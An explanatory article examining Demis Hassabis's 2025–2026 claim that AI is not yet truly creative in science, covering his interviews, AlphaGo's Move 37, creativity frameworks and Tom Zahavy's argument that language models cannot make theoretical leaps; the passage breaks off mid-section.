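# Demis Hassabis's claim that AI is not yet genuinely creative in science

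## What Hassabis said and when

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it builds Google's Gemini models. In interviews between January 2025 and January 2026, he argued that AI had become good at solving problems people gave it but could not yet come up with an important new theory, conjecture or game by itself. He calls this missing ability "true creativity". He also holds that creativity separates great scientists from good ones, and that AI will one day have it.

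Hassabis is best known for two AI systems, AlphaGo and AlphaFold. AlphaGo beat a world champion, Lee Sedol, at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, a problem that had been unsolved for fifty years. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal *Dædalus*, describes how AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades. Hassabis's team then used it to predict the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science. He and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. By Hassabis's own standard, neither system shows genuine creativity, because people had already invented Go and posed the protein problem.

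Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind during all of these interviews. He left that post on 5 August 2026 to become the laboratory's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). *Demis Hassabis*, a CEOInterviews.AI profile covering his appearances up to October 2026, gives the same two titles. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change as a move away from daily management and towards AGI. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

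### The terms he uses

Most of the systems Hassabis has in mind are large language models (LLMs). An LLM learns to predict what comes next from large amounts of text, and its developers then train it further to answer questions, reason and act. Hassabis often says "foundation models" instead, a broader term that also covers models of images and video.

In *Dædalus*, Hassabis named the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of the prime numbers, as the kind of thing he would want an AI to come up with. A hypothesis is a proposed explanation that observation or experiment can test. Despite its name, the Riemann hypothesis was still a conjecture when he wrote, meaning a mathematical statement that someone has put forward as true but nobody has proved. He was asking for an AI that could come up with such a statement itself. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, however hard, would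 solve a problem that someone else had posed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and Hassabis uses a demanding one: a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He takes the mind as the measure because the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence can exist. On this definition, an AGI would have to be capable of inventing theories such as general relativity, because some people have done so. A system that can't do this is not AGI, however well it performs at other tasks.

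In January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz objected that a machine able to do all this should be called superintelligence. Hassabis replied that Einstein and Feynman came up with new theories using ordinary human brains, so the feat is rare but human. He would keep "superintelligence" for things that no person can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions. One can reject his definition of AGI and still think he is right about creativity. The definition matters here mainly because the dates he has given are for AGI, and he has given no separate date for the first great conjecture made by a machine.

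### The statements in order

In *Demis Hassabis*, an interview on the Nobel Prize's website, Hassabis says that AI systems are tools that are very good at finding patterns in data but can't work out the right question, hypothesis or conjecture. He says those all have to come from the human scientist.

Hassabis made the claim more fully in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview published in the newsletter Big Technology on 23 January 2025. Asked what it would take to reach AGI, he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. He then singled out the ability of systems "to invent their own hypotheses or conjectures about science", which he said he had always used as a benchmark for AGI. He said AI could play Go at the level of a world champion, but asked, "could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether a system could have come up with relativity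 from the information that Einstein had. He thought systems were "still pretty far away" from that.

In an interview at the All-In Summit, a conference in the United States, in September 2025, Hassabis told his host, David Friedberg, that AI still lacks true creativity. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said today's systems "can't come up with a new conjecture yet", or a new hypothesis, although they may be able to prove a statement that a person gives them. When Friedberg later asked what was missing, Hassabis compared good scientists with great ones. Both are technically very capable, he said, but "the great scientist is more creative" and might notice a pattern in another subject and apply it to the problem at hand. He said AI did not yet have the reasoning and thinking capabilities for that kind of breakthrough. He also dismissed as nonsense the description of current models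 as "PhD intelligences", which he attributed to competitors, because the same chatbots could still make mistakes in school mathematics and simple counting.

He introduced the comparison with the words "I always say", so it was evidently a remark he made often by then, and it may well appear in other recordings.

Two long interviews followed in January 2026, and only one of them bears on creativity. The first was the debut episode of CNBC's podcast The Tech Download, on 15 January. The Tech Download's *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely* (2026), the episode's description, lists reasoning, planning and continual learning (learning that goes on after developers have finished training a model) as the things current models lack. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), a detailed summary of the interview, adds an understanding of the physical world, which Hassabis hopes to supply with world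 models (internal models of how the world behaves). Neither account mentions scientific creativity, so the interview is poor evidence for the claim about creativity, though it is good evidence for his timeline. The summary also includes his remark that inventing something is about 100 times harder than copying it, but he was talking about whether Chinese AI companies could go beyond what others had already built, not about AI's own creativity.

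The second interview was with Kantrowitz again, live at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stellar Moments dates the podcast to 23 January, and Kantrowitz (2026) published the transcript on 29 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Kantrowitz had quoted Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as wishing everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis said "absolutely not". To count as AGI, a system would have to come up with "a breakthrough conjecture", which is "much harder" than solving one, or with a new theory of physics on the order of general relativity. Solving an equation or an existing conjecture would not be enough. He said today's systems were "nowhere near that", however many Erdős problems they solved. These are questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which AI systems had begun to answer. Hassabis welcomed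 those results but thought them far from true invention. In another interview at Davos, with the *Economic Times*, he said that AGI should generate new theories, according to Telecomlive's *ET@Davos 2026*.

Read literally, the September statement is that AI cannot produce a new conjecture at all. That is too strong, because any LLM can write out a mathematical statement that nobody has made before, even if it is dull or false. The Davos statement is much easier to defend because the word "breakthrough" limits it to conjectures of great importance. The conversation in *Dædalus* includes a similarly qualified request, for "a beautiful or meaningful conjecture". It seems fair to read the September remark, made on stage without notes, in light of these more careful ones.

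*Dædalus* printed that conversation in its Winter/Spring 2026 issue. An endnote cites a paper dated 12 November 2025, so the text was finished after that date, around the same time as the December and January interviews. The conversation is probably the most considered statement of the claim. Hassabis gives the lack of true creativity as one reason he does not think today's systems are close to AGI. "Asking the right question is the hardest part of science", he says, adding that nobody fully understands how human experts do it. His interviewer, James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, does not press him on the point.

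Hassabis may have had commercial reasons both to make this claim and to avoid it, though neither would show whether it is true. As the head of a company that sells AI, he has an obvious reason to praise it, yet he was playing down what it could do. But he also told Kantrowitz that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, and in the same answer he counted Google DeepMind's "deep and rich research bench" as an advantage in finding them. It suits a laboratory that prides itself on research if only new research can close the gap.

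### Which recording carries the wording

Some accounts wrongly attribute the claim to a January 2026 episode of *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*. The podcast's episode list has no entries between 16 December 2025, when the presenter, Hannah Fry, interviewed Hassabis, and 10 March 2026, when she discussed AlphaGo with two of his colleagues. Fry closed the December episode by announcing that the season was over and that the podcast would return in 2026.

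The December episode does not contain the wording either. In the Versolexis transcript, which runs to the end of the programme, Hassabis never compares great scientists with good ones. He says current systems lack consistency, more reliable reasoning, continual learning and a better sense of when the model is uncertain, but he does not list creativity. He does mention creativity elsewhere, saying that some hallucination (a model's confident invention of things that are not so) might be useful for creative work. He also wonders what image and video generators will mean for artists and film-makers. And he suggests that scientists could one day build AGI, compare it with the human mind, and see what remains special about the mind: "Maybe that's creativity, maybe it's emotions, maybe it's dreaming". That last remark is about what any machine could ever do, not what the machines of 2025 could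 do. The transcript is automatic and may well get single words wrong, but such errors would not remove a whole argument.

Hassabis came closest to the attributed wording on 17 February 2026 at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore, while discussing scientific taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing. He divided it into intuition and creativity, called it probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic, and said that it "separates the great scientists from the good scientists", according to the transcript in IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT*.

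The claim in its usual form appears to combine statements from different occasions. The comparison of scientists comes from September 2025 and again, in terms of taste, from February 2026. The breakthrough conjecture comes from Davos in January 2026. It is unclear how the podcast came to be included, but one plausible explanation is that someone working from notes confused two programmes, because Kantrowitz brought up at Davos something Hassabis had said on the Google DeepMind podcast. The error has little effect on the substance of the claim. Hassabis made the comparison both before and after January, and in January he said that AI was nowhere near the kind of invention he had in mind. It is safe to say that he held both views that month, as long as the September sentence is not attributed to a January recording.

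### What "not yet" leaves open

Hassabis was describing the AI systems of the time, and he plainly expects later ones to be creative. At the All-In Summit he followed the remark about great scientists with "one day AI will be able to do this". In *Dædalus* he says that "intuition is not magic". People use the word for knowledge that the brain has acquired through experience and cannot consciously spell out, and he thinks an AI system could eventually model the process. He went further in the December podcast, telling Fry that, if he had to guess, a Turing machine (Alan Turing's abstract model of an ordinary computer) might be able to model everything in the universe. He works on that assumption until physics shows him otherwise. On that view, machines could in principle be creative.

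Hassabis's dates for AGI have changed more than his definitions. In January 2025 he thought AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In September 2025 he said five to ten years, and he repeated that range in the December podcast and both of the long January interviews. Counted from January 2026, that is 2031 to 2036, at least three years later than his estimate a year earlier. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a Bloomberg interview, he also gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. This is slightly more hopeful than "five to ten years", though the estimates are so rough that the difference may not mean much. In August 2026 he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand", in a message quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

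These dates are for AGI, and genuine creativity could arrive sooner. His definition of AGI also requires continual learning, consistency and long-term planning, and at Davos he added physical skills that robots still lack. A system might propose a great conjecture while failing at several of these. On his own assumptions, his timeline therefore gives only the latest date for machine creativity.

He discusses the years in between only once, when he tells Manyika that for "the next decade or so" scientists should think of AI as a tool, and that conjectures and hypotheses will come from the human experts. This forecast is bolder than "not yet". A single important theory or conjecture from an AI in the summer of 2026 would count against it. That result would not affect his description of the systems that existed in January, although "nowhere near" would then look like a poor estimate of the distance.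 A result from between January and December 2026 can therefore settle whether the same words would be true in December without settling whether Hassabis was right when he spoke.

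## What he means by creativity

Hassabis uses "creativity" broadly to mean coming up with something original that serves a purpose. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) notes that researchers who study creativity start from almost the same two conditions, originality and value. Budd, a mathematician, and Scarfe, who runs the interview programme Machine Learning Street Talk, recount that Hassabis described three levels of creativity at a 2023 panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. He calls invention "true creativity".

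Interpolation means producing a new instance that lies between examples the system has seen. Hassabis's example is a program that learns from millions of pictures of cats and then draws an average-looking cat. Extrapolation means going beyond the examples, and he cites a move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Invention would mean coming up with Go itself, or chess, or general relativity.

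### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its Move 37 in the second game looked so odd that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

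AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but it could find a move that humans would hardly ever play because of how it combined learning with search. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described the design in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, published about six weeks before the match, using the version that had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. They trained one neural network, the policy network, on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, and it was right on 57% of unseen examples. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. They used the self-play games to train a value network, which estimates from a position who will win.

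During a game, AlphaGo simulated many continuations from the current position. At each step, it chose the move with the highest Q + u, where Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. AlphaGo scored the position at the end of each simulation by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the finish. After the simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

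The team kept the network trained on human games for P, even though the self-play copy was the stronger player. The whole program played better that way, presumably because people consider a more varied range of promising moves. P was therefore the estimated probability that a human expert would play a given move. For Move 37, it was about 1 in 10,000, according to Google's account of the March 2016 match.

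Under this formula, if the network had given a rival move a 30% chance, the search would have had to try that move about 3,000 times before its bonus fell to that of an untried move with a 1 in 10,000 chance. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that Move 37 therefore needed a very high Q to end up as the most-tried move. AlphaGo's human examples made the move look unlikely, but its own estimates of who would win favoured it. The search also samples some moves at random, so the same trained program could in principle have chosen differently on another run.

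The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual AlphaGo's move was, not how good it was. Most moves that experts never play are bad. Google estimated the same odds for Lee's own Move 78 in the fourth game, which won him the only game he took from AlphaGo. If rarity and success were enough for genuine creativity, the two moves would be equally creative.

Lee and David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, both called Move 37 creative. Silver told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a system learning entirely by itself is "almost the essence of creativity". Hassabis also writes of a "creative spark" and calls the move a glimpse of AI's potential to think outside the box. But he puts it at the level of extrapolation, because AlphaGo found a new strategy within a game that people had given it.

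Drawing a line there has some independent support. Budd and Scarfe report the philosopher Marta Halina's point that AlphaGo could not play even mild variants of Go without retraining. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers led by Adam Gleave trained an opponent against KataGo, a Go program stronger than AlphaGo. The opponent played Go poorly but won 97% of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into blunders. This fits Hassabis's diagnosis that AI systems lack high-level concepts they can truly understand and recombine. It isn't proof, though, because a program can have blind spots and still find something new, as human inventors do.

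### What changes when the task is to invent Go

Hassabis told Manyika in their conversation that he looks for three features when deciding whether a problem suits today's AI methods. The problem should have a vast number of possible combinations, enough data or a simulator to learn a model of them, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Choosing a move in Go has all three, since there are about 10^170 possible positions, a computer can generate as many practice games as needed, and each game ends with a winner.

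Inventing Go also involves a vast number of combinations, since the possible sets of rules are endless, but it largely lacks the other features. The rules are no longer fixed, because the inventor has to choose them. Winning doesn't help either, because it shows who played better, not whether the game was worth playing. Hassabis has said he would ask a human designer for a game that takes five minutes to learn and more than a lifetime to master, is beautiful, and can be finished in three or four hours. A program could check the learning time and playing time fairly easily, but there is no agreed measure of beauty. The program could estimate depth by measuring how long a self-taught player keeps improving, although the player might improve for just as long at a game that was merely complicated.

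Chess shows how subtle the target is. Hassabis, who designed computer games before he worked on AI, thinks much of the appeal of chess comes from the bishop and the knight. They move in completely different ways but are worth about the same, so exchanging one for the other changes the kind of position a player wants without giving either side an obvious advantage. This balance emerges only over a huge number of games and can't be seen in any single rule.

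AI can already do part of this work. According to Budd and Scarfe, researchers have used AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learns from the rules alone, to explore variants of chess much faster than people could alone. Hassabis has imagined a similar tool that would play a designer's game tens of millions of times overnight and adjust the rules to make it fairer. In both cases, people supply the original game and decide what counts as an improvement. In a 2025 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), Hassabis said that systems of the time would be unable to narrow a request like "invent a game as good as Go" to something tractable.

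Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist whose work Budd and Scarfe draw on heavily, would object to looking for an objective at all. He argues that the steps leading to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that only rewards getting closer will miss them. YouTube, for example, began as a video dating site. Stanley proposes searching for novelty and seeing where it leads. Hassabis told Fridman that a search needs an objective to guide it because the space is too large to explore at random, but he also said that a "naive search on top of a model" would not be enough to find a really good conjecture. The two seem to agree that AlphaGo's method is not enough for invention, but to disagree about what should replace it.

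The Go example explains very well what Hassabis means, but a conjecture or a theory would be a more practical test. As far as anyone knows, no single person invented Go as people play it now, and Hassabis says that humanity balanced the pieces of chess over hundreds of years. Players discovered much of the depth of both games only by studying them for generations. A new game, whoever designed it, would have no such record of study in its first year. A new physical theory can at least make a prediction that someone can check, and a mathematician can often tell fairly soon whether a conjecture connects with other problems.

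### Research taste

Hassabis gave his fullest account of research taste in the February 2026 fireside chat at the Indian Institute of Science, where he divided it into intuition and creativity. AlphaGo arguably had something like intuition for Go, since its networks picked out promising moves before the search examined them. But it learned to do this by winning and losing games, and scientists have no comparable way to score their questions.

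On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said that a good conjecture ideally splits the remaining possibilities in two, so that scientists learn something useful whether it turns out true or false. He added that it should be falsifiable, and testable with the technology of the day. In information theory, a yes-or-no question gives the most information, one bit, when both answers are equally likely. If one answer has a 99% chance, the question gives only about 0.08 bits on average. Twenty even splits can single out one possibility from about a million.

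This covers only part of taste, since a coin toss also yields one bit and isn't science. A question's value depends on which possibilities it divides, and no formula determines which ones to choose. Even splits are also somewhat at odds with breakthroughs, because many great ideas looked improbable to nearly everyone at first, much as Move 37 did.

At the institute, Hassabis said that he had learned a lot about taste from his doctoral supervisor, Eleanor Maguire, but that nobody can acquire it passively. He expects machines to need "active experimentation" of the kind that graduate students go through. Govindan Rangarajan, the institute's director, emphasized the teacher more. He thought that training a model on many people's ratings tends to average out their preferences and so is a poor way to produce unusual judgement. He would rather apprentice a model to one master scientist, who would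 correct it constantly. Neither man offered results, so these are ideas for experiments. Even if Rangarajan's plan worked, it would be hard to say how much of the taste belonged to the model rather than its teacher.

### How his levels compare with Boden's

Margaret Boden, a British cognitive scientist, developed a widely used classification of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing conceptual space, such as the rules of a game or the conventions of a musical style. Transformational creativity changes the space itself, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before.

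Budd and Scarfe classify AlphaGo as exploratory but not transformational, which closely matches Hassabis's "extrapolation". The other levels match less well. Interpolation is much more modest than combinational creativity, because an average-looking cat is a blend and has none of the surprise of an unfamiliar combination. Hassabis himself expects the biggest advances of the next ten to twenty years to come from combining different fields. If he is right, Boden's scheme would class some of the most important discoveries as combinational, and Hassabis would surely not rank them as interpolation.

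An invention also need not be transformational. General relativity was transformational because it changed what physicists meant by space and time. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, has occupied mathematicians since 1742, but it added a question to arithmetic without changing the concepts, and anyone who knows what a prime is can understand it. It would probably count as exploratory under Boden's scheme, whereas Hassabis would presumably consider a machine's first statement of it a breakthrough. They can differ on the same result because Boden sorts ideas by what they do to existing concepts, while Hassabis cares at least as much about who came up with the question.

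### Is the definition a good one?

Great scientists may differ from good ones in persistence, luck and choice of problem as well as in creativity. Hassabis counts choice of problem as part of taste, so it poses no difficulty for him. Persistence and luck are real alternatives, though, and he bases his remark on experience rather than on a study of scientists' careers. He has himself wanted to build a working computer model of a cell for about 25 years, and if he succeeds, stubbornness will deserve some of the credit. But his claim about AI requires only that machines lack creativity, not that creativity is the whole difference between great and good scientists. And a lack of persistence can hardly be what holds machines back, since a program can play hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

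Luck is a bigger problem, because a system that produces 100,000 conjectures might hit on an important one by accident. Somebody would then have to notice it. If a mathematician picks it out, most of the taste was the mathematician's. The case for calling the system creative is much better if it ranks that conjecture first and can explain why.

Relativity may also seem an unfair bar, since almost no physicist has produced anything comparable and we don't conclude that the rest have no creativity. Hassabis's answer follows from his definition of AGI, which he said in the January 2026 interview that CMSWire also carried includes "the highest levels of human creativity". This is a reasonable defence of a demanding definition of AGI, but a weaker one of the statement that AI has no true creativity, because a system could fall far short of Einstein and still pose questions as good as a capable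 professor's. Such questions would not meet his bar, but they would show that creativity comes in degrees and that machines have some of it.

Hassabis proposes training a model only on knowledge from before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery (the Einstein test). The cutoff he suggested was 1900 in the Fridman interview, 1910 in *Dædalus* and 1911 in Bangalore. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, so a model would have to come up with it under the 1900 cutoff but could learn it from its training data under the later two. All three versions would count a rediscovery as creative, so Hassabis requires an idea to be new only to the system, not to the world.

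The most serious objection is that solving a posed problem can itself require invention. Around 1830 Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group to answer an old question about which polynomial equations can be solved with a general formula. Mathematicians and physicists now use groups widely, and groups matter far more than the question that led to them. The objection also applies to relativity, one of Hassabis's two favourite examples. Other physicists were also trying to fit gravity together with special relativity, so Einstein's great originality lay in the concepts of his answer more than in the question. The Riemann hypothesis, Hassabis's other favourite example, became famous as a question, so he is using "creativity" both for inventing concepts and for posing questions.

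Hassabis could reply, correctly, that most solutions introduce no new concept. A long and difficult proof may only combine known techniques. He could also accept Galois as an inventor because group theory was a new theory, whatever prompted it. But then it isn't enough to say that a system "only" solved a conjecture, as he said of the Erdős problems at Davos. We also have to examine how the system solved it, including in the AI proofs of 2026.

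Mark Runco, a creativity researcher whom Budd and Scarfe discuss, has a stricter standard than Hassabis. He thinks creativity also requires authenticity and intent, meaning that the work expresses the creator's own beliefs and motives. By that standard, AI produces only "pseudo-creativity". Budd and Scarfe reply that a jet flies by quite different processes from an albatross, yet nobody calls it pseudo-flying. Hassabis can leave motives aside because his tests concern what a system comes up with.

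### Four criteria for judging a result

Because the definition bundles several achievements together, it helps to judge an AI result on four separate points.

1. Who posed the question? Every system receives some instruction, so the test is how much the instruction settled. A request to prove a particular statement has already posed the question. A request for an interesting conjecture in number theory leaves most of that work to the system.
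2. Who chose the approach? People may have supplied the key idea, broken the problem into steps, or selected one promising answer from thousands. Prompts, logs and the researchers' own accounts are the best evidence here.
3. Did a new concept appear? A good sign is that other researchers can define the idea separately from the original problem and use it elsewhere, as they did with groups.
4. Did experts find it important? Hassabis's own version is a conjecture that "mathematicians agree is super meaningful". The judgement should come from people outside the team that built the system, and it may take years.

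AlphaFold was very important, but biologists posed its problem, Hassabis's team chose the approach, and it introduced no new theory of how proteins fold. For Move 37, people set the goal and designed the search, but AlphaGo found the move, which Go players then studied closely. The move was a new strategy, though hardly a new concept that anyone could use outside Go.

A new conjecture would meet Hassabis's standard if the system posed the question and experts found it important. A new theory would also need a new concept. A solution to someone else's problem that introduces an important new concept is a borderline case. It would not count under what he said at Davos, but his admiration for relativity suggests that he should accept it. He told Manyika that he would want to see several examples before he considered a system even a candidate for AGI.

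## Arguments about whether language models can invent theories

Hassabis has said more about what AI lacks than why. The fullest attempt to explain the gap is by his colleague Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaProof, an AI system that proves mathematical statements. Zahavy's paper, *LLMs can't jump* (2026), argues that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the step that takes a scientist from experience to a new theory. He writes that he took up the question after an interview in which Hassabis called scientific invention the highest form of creativity. His paper therefore develops Hassabis's view more than it independently supports it.

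The paper came out on 27 January 2026, within days of the Davos interview. The International Conference on Machine Learning later included it in its 2026 programme as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than new experiments. The conference abstract, *Position*, keeps the claim that LLMs are structurally incapable.

### Three kinds of inference

Zahavy takes his scheme from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by how they connect a rule, a case and a result. In Peirce's example, the rule is that all the beans in a bag are white, the case is that certain beans came from that bag, and the result is that those beans are white.

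Deduction starts from the rule and the case and reaches the result. Induction starts from cases and results and reaches the rule, as when someone draws many white beans from a bag and concludes that the rest are white too. Abduction starts from the rule and a surprising result and reaches the case, as when someone who knows the bag holds only white beans finds white beans on the table next to it and guesses that they came from the bag. Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, since the beans on the table might have come from somewhere else.

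In this example, the person making the guess already knows the rule. Doctors reason this way when they match symptoms to a disease, and LLMs can do it too. But Einstein had to come up with the rule. Zahavy allows for this by adding, in brackets, that abduction may also infer "a new Rule", and his whole argument depends on that addition.

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy concedes that LLMs can pick the most plausible explanation from a set of known candidates. He denies only that they can perform "manipulative abduction", which means inventing a cause that nobody has yet put into words. Zahavy doesn't concede this in the January paper, although he says there that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already tests the logical part of the leap. The narrower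 claim, that LLMs can't perform manipulative abduction, is much easier to defend and closer to what Hassabis means by invention.

### How Einstein reached general relativity

Zahavy's case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory had only one known failure, a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Einstein wanted a new theory mostly for conceptual reasons. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, while electricity and magnetism worked through fields. Special relativity also applied only to observers moving at constant velocity, and Einstein saw no reason for them to have a special status.

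While writing a review article, Einstein imagined someone falling from the roof of a house. Anything the person lets go of falls alongside them, so gravity seems to disappear in their immediate surroundings. Conversely, if a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space releases some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, and they all appear to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of. The same thing happens in a room on Earth. Einstein concluded that uniform acceleration and a uniform gravitational field have the same local effects, which is the equivalence principle.

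Newton's theory could already accommodate half of this. In it, m_i·a = m_g·g, where m_i is a body's resistance to acceleration, m_g is the mass that gravity pulls on, g is the strength of gravity and a is the resulting acceleration. All bodies fall with the same acceleration only because m_i and m_g are equal. Experimenters had confirmed this equality to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory did not explain it. In the accelerating box, no force acts on the objects, so their falling alike needs no further explanation.

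The principle also goes further than Newton because it applies to light. A light beam crossing the box seems to curve downwards as the floor accelerates upwards, so gravity must bend light too. In a box three metres wide on Earth, the beam would drop by less than the width of a proton, so no one could have found the effect in ordinary data.

In 1912 Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. They listed what the new theory had to satisfy, including agreement with Newton's law when gravity is weak. Grossmann found almost the right equation in 1913, but they rejected it because they wrongly believed it failed that requirement. The mistake cost them two years. In November 1915 Einstein submitted four papers in four weeks. The third accounted for Mercury's drift, and the fourth gave the final equations:

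R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. Arthur Eddington measured starlight bending around the Sun four years later.

Zahavy counts most of the work after 1912 as deduction. He thinks an LLM that started with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the theory, and might even catch the 1913 mistake. The AI-written proofs of 2026 make this easier to believe. But he thinks an LLM could not have produced the equivalence principle.

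The division is probably too simple. The idea of the falling observer does not logically imply that gravity is curvature. Einstein reached that second idea only five years later, and it looks like a separate leap. An LLM given the full list of requirements from 1913 would start with much more than the idea of the falling observer.

### Why Zahavy rejects the compression view

Zahavy mainly argues against the idea that discovery is a kind of data compression, which he associates with the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. On this view, a good theory keeps the sum L(T) + L(D|T) small, where L(T) is the length of the theory and L(D|T) is the length of the data once the theory has accounted for whatever it can. In Schmidhuber's version, the pleasure of discovery comes from the rate at which observations become simpler to the observer.

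Zahavy replies that in 1907 there was almost nothing left to compress. The errors in Newtonian predictions were close to zero, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to rebuild physics. It would probably have explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, Vulcan, which takes only a few extra numbers for a mass and an orbit, whereas curved spacetime requires a whole branch of mathematics before it makes the description any shorter.

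This is a good argument against a program that fits curves to planetary positions, but LLMs learn from text, and physicists had written about their discomfort with action at a distance. Zahavy himself finds it plausible that an AI could notice the clash between a constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. His argument therefore depends on the difference between noticing a contradiction and finding the idea that resolves it.

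The data also contained a clue that was not an error. Newton's theory uses two kinds of mass and needs a separate statement that they are always equal, while Einstein's uses only one kind. In a passage that Zahavy quotes, Einstein calls the equal fall of all bodies an "uncommonly peculiar experimental law". A compressor could in principle have gained from using one kind of mass, but only very little, and physics has many small coincidences that don't lead to new theories.

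Zahavy considers a similar objection, that Einstein was compressing hypotheses rather than data when he unified inertia and gravity. He answers that a theory's simplicity often becomes clear only after it has been found, and that Einstein worked through abandoned tensors and incorrect equations before he reached his. Zahavy seems to be right, because compression is much more useful for judging a finished theory than for finding a new one.

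### World models and what else Hassabis thinks is missing

Zahavy proposes that the equivalence principle came from embodied simulation rather than from data or logic. In embodied simulation, a person imagines a physical situation and draws on memories of what such situations feel like. Einstein himself said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Zahavy thinks an LLM's symbols lack the connection to experience that Einstein's had, because the model is trained on text about falling and has never fallen.

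Hassabis proposes to supply that connection with world models. In the December 2025 podcast, he told Hannah Fry that these models understand cause and effect in the physical world, including how things move and behave. He thinks language contains more of this knowledge than even linguists imagined. But some of it, such as smells or the angles of a robot's joints, is hard to put into words, and a system may have to learn it from experience.

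Hassabis and Zahavy disagree about what counts as evidence of understanding. Hassabis thinks that generating a realistic world takes some understanding of how that world works, according to the Versolexis transcript. Zahavy has a stricter standard, and says that Google's video generator, Veo, shows an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. He has more hope for Genie, Google's interactive world model, because an agent can act inside the world it generates and see what follows. He writes that an AI would have to be able to cut the elevator cable to repeat Einstein's thought experiment.

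Zahavy, not Hassabis, connects world models with forming hypotheses. In the podcast, Hassabis mainly wants world models for robots, assistants and simulating things like weather and materials. He says scientists could run a simulation millions of times with slightly different starting conditions, and he likes the idea of letting curious agents explore one, but he never argues that new theories come from mental simulation.

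Another problem with using a world model to find new physics is that its training teaches it the old physics. Hassabis told Fry that his teams were using game engines to build tests for Genie, with balls rolling down tracks and pendulums swinging, to see whether it had learned Newton's laws exactly. At the time it had learned only approximations. A perfect score would mean that it simulated Newtonian physics exactly. An agent in that simulation that cut the elevator cable would see objects float, as Newton predicts, but it would not see gravity bend light. Einstein's leap was to treat the floating as a principle that held for all of physics. Zahavy acknowledges that turning a simulation into axioms is "the critical bottleneck", and a world model does not do this by itself.

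Hassabis's other missing pieces are less dramatic, but they fit the history at least as well. The first is something like the search that AlphaGo ran on top of its networks, which he thinks today's LLMs still need. Models already spend time thinking before they answer, but he said they didn't reliably use that time to check their work, and he guessed that developers were "maybe only 50% of the way there". After that, he would like a system that discovers knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero did without human games.

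He also wants models to learn continually and be consistent. Einstein worked on gravity for eight years and learned from each failed attempt, whereas an LLM's training stops before people start using it. Notes and long prompts can make up for some of this, but probably not for years of changing one's mind. Consistency matters because one unchecked error can badly damage a good idea, as the 1913 mistake shows. Developers can reduce both weaknesses step by step, so if his diagnosis is right, the gap may well close gradually.

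### Does the leap need a body?

Several replies to Zahavy appeared in August 2026. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, accepts that a body is one way to arrive at new ideas but denies that every scientific abduction needs one. He concentrates on "identity abduction", the proposal that two structures from different fields are the same thing. To perform it, a system has to come up with the match itself, state exactly which part corresponds to which, and derive something that can be checked.

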